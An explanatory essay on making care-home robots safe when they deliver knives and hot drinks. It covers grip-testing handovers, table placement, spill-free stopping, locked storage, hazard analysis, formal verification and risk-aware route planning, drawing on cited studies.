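Studies cited in *Data-driven Grip Force Variation in Robot-Human Handovers* (2023) found that people pass objects to each other in about half a second. The giver looks after the object's safety and the receiver sets the timing, according to *Object Handovers* (2020), a review of the research. In *A Multimodal Data Set of Human Handovers with Design Implications* (2023), most givers took longer to let go of a heavier baton, and even longer when they couldn't see well.

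Many robots follow a cruder rule and open the gripper once somebody pulls hard enough. The robot in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* (2025) let go at a pull of 3 newtons, about the weight of 300 grams, or after ten seconds if nobody had pulled that hard. That was reasonable for volunteers helping it fill a shelf. In a care home, a resident who stumbles and grabs at the knife would pull harder than 3 newtons, and the robot would release it. A resident with a weak grip might not manage to pull that hard, and after ten seconds the robot would drop the knife, or a full cup, into her lap.

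Li, Shao and Hsu (2026), in *Active Contact Sensing for Robust Robot-to-Human Object Handover*, developed a robot that tests the person's grip before letting go:

1. Once somebody touches the object, the robot moves it slightly up and down, aiming at points no more than two centimetres away.
2. A sensor in the wrist measures how the hand resists. Software estimates one number for resistance to upward movement and another for downward movement, using data from the past second.
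3. The gripper opens only if, at a confidence level of 99%, the hand could support half the object's weight and push with at least 0.5 newtons both upwards and downwards.

A hand that has closed around the object resists when the object moves up or down, while a hand that brushes against it from below resists only when it moves down, and so fails the test.

Twelve blindfolded people each received ten rigid household objects, from a set of 30, with this method and with two simpler ones. Three experts then judged from video whether the person had a firm grip when the robot let go.

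| Rule for letting go | Firm grip at release |
|---|---|
| Test the grip with small movements | 97.5% (117 of 120) |
| Let go at any force above 1 newton | 67.5% (81 of 120) |
| Let go when the person carries about 80% of the weight | 65% (78 of 120) |

Under the 1-newton rule, the robot often dropped objects as soon as they touched a hand. Under the weight rule, it dropped light objects too early and sometimes never released heavy ones, because people held them without lifting. The blindfolds make the results relevant to residents with poor sight. Some participants found the new method slow, but in a care home, dropping fewer objects is worth the delay.

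The method still failed in one handover in 40. A home where a robot delivered one bare knife a day could expect it to let go before the resident had a firm grip about once every six weeks, even if residents held objects as well as the participants did. Some residents would do worse. A person passes the test by supporting half the object's weight for a moment, so a resident with a weak grip may pass and then drop the object five seconds later.

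A tremor causes a less obvious problem. Li and colleagues calculate the robot's uncertainty from its own movements and a fixed allowance for noise, so a shaking hand would not increase the calculated uncertainty. The shaking might by chance resemble firm resistance. They report no tests with people who have a tremor, and such tests are among the first things a care-home version would need.

### Putting it on the table

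A robot that puts the object on a table doesn't have to judge whether the person has a secure grip. In *Placing Objects on Table Is Preferred over Direct Handovers*, Phan and Cosgun (2025) had a Stretch robot deliver objects to 25 students aged 18 to 24, either to the hand or to the table in front of them. When the students were busy with a typing game, all of them preferred the table. When they had nothing else to do, 77% still did, and they also rated it as safer.

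Students don't represent care-home residents well, but Phan and Cosgun found two earlier experiments that compared the methods among people with impairments. Participants with motor impairments were evenly divided in their preference, while most of those with visual impairments preferred the table because they could find the object more easily there. Delivery to a table succeeded more often in both experiments.

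The table has its own hazards. A bed table on wheels can roll away, a thin handle is hard to pick up from a flat surface, and a knife left there is within a neighbour's reach. A carer in the room can manage these problems by locking the wheels, opening the box and offering the handle in whatever way suits the resident that morning.

If a carer has to be there anyway, the robot saves only her walk to the kitchen for the knife. But that walk would leave a woman with dementia alone, perhaps just as she is trying to get up, and the carer can spend the time talking with her instead. The larger drawback is the time the carer has to spend there. Stegner and Mutlu (2022), in *Designing for Caregiving*, studied a senior living community in the American Midwest that had at least one caregiver for every ten residents in its assisted-living section, which they describe as slightly better than usual.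 If peeling the apple takes ten minutes, up to nine other people may have to wait. They argue for designing around the resident, the caregiver and the robot together. A safeguard that seems to have no drawbacks when designers consider only the robot may take up a lot of the caregiver's time.

### Getting the knife back

If another resident calls for help while the woman is peeling, the simplest rule is for the carer to take the knife with them. A robot could stay behind and watch through its camera, but it has no safe way to take a knife from someone who has become confused.

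When she has finished, the carer should put the knife back in the box rather than hand it to the robot. Robots can take objects from people, and *Object-Independent Human-to-Robot Handovers using Real Time Robotic Vision* (2020) describes one that detects fingers and avoids gripping them. It was tested in 520 handovers with 13 objects. But the review *Object Handovers* notes that the faster a robot pulls back while the person is still holding on, the greater the forces between them. With a knife, the pull could draw the blade through her hand.

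The robot's software must not close the task just because the robot has delivered the object. Tsai and colleagues point out that cancelling or switching a task doesn't undo its physical effects. In one of their examples, a robot wipes up paint and gets a new order while it is still rinsing the cloth. The cloth may still have paint on it, so the robot shouldn't wipe a pale chair with it until it has checked that the cloth is clean. They propose keeping each safety restriction in the robot's memory until there is evidence that it no longer applies.

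The robot should count the knife as missing until the scale in the drawer registers the right weight in the right slot, even if the robot restarts or the shift changes in the meantime. If the carer has put the knife in her pocket and forgotten it, she gets a reminder. The record should include who approved fetching the knife, when it left the drawer and when it was returned, and anything that nearly went wrong, so that the next nurse who has to approve such a request knows how this one went.

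### A cup of tea instead

The same sequence works for a hot drink, but the dangers come at different points.

| | Fruit knife | Hot tea |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | A locked box removes most of the danger | A lid reduces spills but can come loose |
| Sudden stop | Harmless while the knife is in the box | May throw hot liquid at someone |
| Delivery | A carer opens the box | A stable table within easy reach |
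| Nobody there to receive it | Take it back to the drawer | Put it down out of reach and let it cool |
| An hour later | As dangerous as before | Lukewarm |

The grip test that worked well with rigid objects is a poor choice for an open cup, because moving the cup up and down could spill the tea. If there is a table, the robot should put the drink there rather than hand it to the resident. The cup should be well away from the edge, on the side of her better arm, with the handle towards her. Tea is less likely to scald as it cools, so a home can often have the robot wait a few minutes before it sets off instead of having staff supervise it.

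### Why stopping halfway can be unsafe

A robot carrying an open container of liquid can spill it by stopping suddenly, even though stopping makes most machines safer. In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested two ways of stopping a robot arm holding an open container of water eight centimetres wide. They compared ordinary braking with a method that predicts how the water will slosh and plans the stop so that the surface tilts by no more than about five degrees. The figures below are for water six centimetres deep, at two points in the same movement.

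| Moment of the stop | Ordinary braking | With slosh prediction |
|---|---|---|
| First point | 0.72 s, tilt 26.4° | 0.99 s, tilt 5.0° |
| Second point | 0.70 s, tilt 8.9° | 0.68 s, tilt 5.7° |

In a round container, the liquid rises at the side by roughly the radius times the tangent of the tilt. For a radius of 40 millimetres, that is about 20 millimetres at 26.4 degrees and 3.5 millimetres at five degrees. Tea filled to one centimetre below the rim would therefore have spilled with ordinary braking at the first point and stayed in the cup with the gentler method.

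The arm travels farther during the gentler stop. It was moving at about 0.49 metres per second at the first point. If it slowed evenly, it travelled about 18 centimetres with ordinary braking and 24 with slosh prediction. In those extra six centimetres, the arm could hit a resident who has stepped in front of it. The method also assumes that the arm is free to move in any direction while it stops, so it might swing the cup towards her to keep the tea level. Hynninen and Kyrki mention this limitation and add that mugs with complicated shapes are hard to model.

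A simpler remedy is for staff to leave two centimetres free at the top of a cup of this width, which should just about keep the tea in during the worst of these stops. The resident gets about 100 millilitres less but can have a second cup.

With a bare knife, the worst moment for the robot to stop is when it and the resident are both holding the knife. If the robot opens its gripper, she may drop the knife. If it pulls back, the blade may slide through her fingers, and if it freezes, she may tug until the knife suddenly comes free. Freezing while the carer takes over is probably the least bad choice, but it requires a carer within arm's reach.

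A power failure leaves even fewer options, because a gripper that opens without power drops whatever it holds, while one that stays shut may trap a finger. The better compromise seems to be a gripper that stays shut but has a release lever that a carer can work with one hand, provided that night staff have practised using it. In all of these situations, the box keeps the blade covered whenever the robot stops between the drawer and the table.

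Tsai and colleagues use the term "safe non-completion" for a task that fails without hurting anyone. A robot that can't deliver a hot drink may still be able to steady it, put it down away from people or ask for help, but it has to make sure at least one of these stays possible. If it drives into a narrow gap between two beds with a full cup, every way of stopping may spill tea on somebody. Before it enters the gap, it should therefore work out where it could put the cup down, and it should go slowly enough to do so.

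### Limits built into the robot and the building

Physical restrictions don't depend on an AI model's judgement, so a robot that has no means of unlocking a drawer can't open it, whatever anyone tells it to do.

**Locked storage** suits knives, medicines and drink-thickening powder. An electronic lock that needs a carer's code for each opening prevents the robot from opening the drawer without a carer's approval. The lock should have no connection that lets the robot's software open it.

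**Objects the robot can't grasp** don't need to be locked away. Staff can keep scissors in a tin wider than the gripper's opening, or in a box that takes two hands to open. A better gripper would remove this limit, so the home has to test it again after each upgrade.

**Weight and temperature limits** are useful if they suit the resident. A robot whose motor stalls above one kilogram can't lift a full saucepan. A drinks machine that dispenses tea at a moderate temperature keeps the robot from delivering scalding tea, even if the robot has no temperature sensor.

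**Excluded rooms** are usually marked only on the robot's map, so a robot that has lost track of its position may enter one without detecting the mistake. A closed door or raised threshold will still keep it out, but a threshold can trip residents.

Makers' published specifications are only a partial guide to what a robot can safely hand to a resident. Lio can lift three to five kilograms, but that range describes the strength of its arm and doesn't cover heat or blades. A three-kilogram pot of soup is within the limit but would be dangerous to hand to anyone in bed. Before a home buys a robot, it should get separate written answers about the hottest, heaviest and sharpest things the robot may bring to a person. It should also ask whether hardware or software enforces each limit, or whether the manual only states it.

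These restrictions are blunt, and a drawer that stays locked for everyone can amount to a blanket restriction. Approvals and codes for individual residents reduce the problem, but they require some of the software the lock was meant to make unnecessary.

### Searching for hazards before the robot arrives

A designer working alone will miss things that carers know. The University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare* describes how the project team for CHIRON, a prototype robot that runs along the ceiling and supports frail older adults, held workshops with care providers from hospitals and residential homes. The team turned the results into scenarios, then combined these with a method called Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis to produce a list of safety requirements.

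In a structured analysis of the knife task, designers could go through each action and ask what happens if it comes too early, too late or not at all, or involves the wrong person. Unlocking the box too early exposes the blade in the corridor. Unlocking it for the wrong person gives the knife to a neighbour. If the box never unlocks, a frustrated resident may try to force it open.

Designers need to search the surroundings for hazards separately, because many have nothing to do with the robot's task. A grandchild may be visiting, the call button's cable may be looped round the bed table, or the fire alarm may go off while the knife is out. A designer who starts from the robot's list of actions would probably miss the fire alarm, but a night nurse might quickly think of it.

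### What a proof covers

Once the rules are written down, a computer can check them through formal verification, which uses mathematics to test whether the rules hold in every situation that a model of the task allows. An early example involved Care-O-bot, a German service robot with an arm. In the 2010s, British researchers translated the rules it followed in an experimental house into input for a model checker, the kind of program that later searched every run of the simulated rescue robot. They could then check, for instance, whether the robot would always eventually warn someone about an open fridge door.

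Suppose the model of the knife task contains five yes-or-no facts: the nurse has approved, a carer is in the room, the box is locked, the resident is holding the knife, and the drawer slot is full. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the checker can follow every possible sequence of them.

1. The designer wants to prove that the box never unlocks unless a carer is in the room.
2. The first version of the rules checks for the carer when the robot sets off. The proof fails, and the checker prints a counterexample in which the carer leaves to answer a bell while the robot is on its way.
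3. The designer moves the check to the moment of unlocking. Now the proof succeeds.
4. The designer then tries to prove that the knife always returns to the drawer. This fails however good the rules are, because the carer might never put the knife back in the box. The proof works only with the added assumption that she eventually does.

The proof covers every order of events in the model, including ones that no tester would have tried. But it assumes that the software registers a carer in the room only when one is there. If the robot detects carers by their badges, the proof doesn't guarantee that a carer is present when the robot detects a badge.

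Probabilities can make this assumption visible. Suppose a carer leaves early in one delivery out of 20, and the badge reader wrongly registers her as present once in 1,000 times. If these events are independent, the box unlocks with no carer present once in 20,000 deliveries, or about every 55 years at one knife delivery a day. But a carer who runs to an emergency may leave behind her cardigan with the badge on it. If this happens in one early departure out of ten, the rate rises to one in 200 deliveries, or nearly twice a year, even though the rules and the proof are the same.

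### A robot that replans its route

Researchers at the University of York have applied this kind of analysis to a robot that changes its plans while people move around it. The software represents a home as a network of places and paths, where each path has a length, a level of risk and a probability that the robot will get through (Stefanakos, 2026, *The Growing Need for Assistive Robots*). The team adapted Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route, to also find the route most likely to succeed.

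In a made-up example, a 12-metre route through the day room has three sections with success probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.88. A 30-metre route along the back corridor has four sections of 0.99 each, which multiply to 0.96. The robot has to weigh the extra 18 metres against reducing its chance of getting stuck from about 12% to 4%.

Before the robot sets off, a probabilistic model checker calculates how likely each candidate plan is to complete the whole mission. Another part of the system predicts where a person will walk and assigns a higher risk to nearby paths. If the way is blocked, the robot can take another path or ask the person to move. If no option is safe enough, it waits, watches and plans again.

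The team tested the system in simulation and on a TIAGo, a one-armed wheeled robot, in a home-like setting. When people moved less predictably, the robot chose longer but safer routes. Its sensors worked independently of the planner, so it also avoided collisions when someone didn't move as predicted. Stefanakos gives no failure rates, so the tests support the approach in principle but don't establish how often it would fail in a care home.

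The robot's spoken requests, such as "please move to the left", would need changing in a care home because left and right confused at least one older participant in the Kompaï tests, and a resident with dementia may not respond at all. The robot should also call a carer after waiting for a set time, because a delay could be harmful if it is carrying an inhaler.

The "safest" route in this system is the one on which the robot is most likely to complete its task. But the robot can fail without hurting anyone, for example by dropping its box in an empty corridor, and it can deliver on time after frightening a resident into a fall. A care home would want a separate estimate of harm for each route, weighted towards the residents who live along it.

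### Situations nobody modelled

A proof or a planner can account only for what its model contains. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm touches only the lamp and passes every collision check, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. In a resident's room, the call button's cable could pull over a cup of tea in the same way.

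They distinguish two things that can go wrong as a situation changes. The robot's rules may no longer fit, as when it misses the cord, or it may have the right rules but no way left to obey them, as when it detects a person too late to stop without spilling. One experiment they cite suggests that the first problem deserves more attention. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, a system called CORE used camera images to work out which areas to avoid. Its remaining failures came from misreading the scene or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from crossing a correctly drawn boundary.

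When a robot can't tell whether the cord is caught, they propose that it look from another angle or ask before moving anything. This is sensible for a lamp, but a care-home robot that inspects every cable might take twenty minutes to bring a cup of tea. Fixing the call-button cable to the bed frame would remove the hazard for every robot and for the carers.

Their suggested test is easier to adopt. A tester keeps the request and the visible scene the same and changes one fact that matters for safety, such as whether the cup is cold, warm or dangerously hot. If the robot behaves identically each time, it isn't using that fact. A care home could ask for similar tests that vary whether the carer is present or called away, whether the knife is back in its slot or still under the pillow, and whether the resident's approval is valid or an hour out of date. Testers can use a blunt dummy knife and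 coloured water, and a staff member can play the resident.
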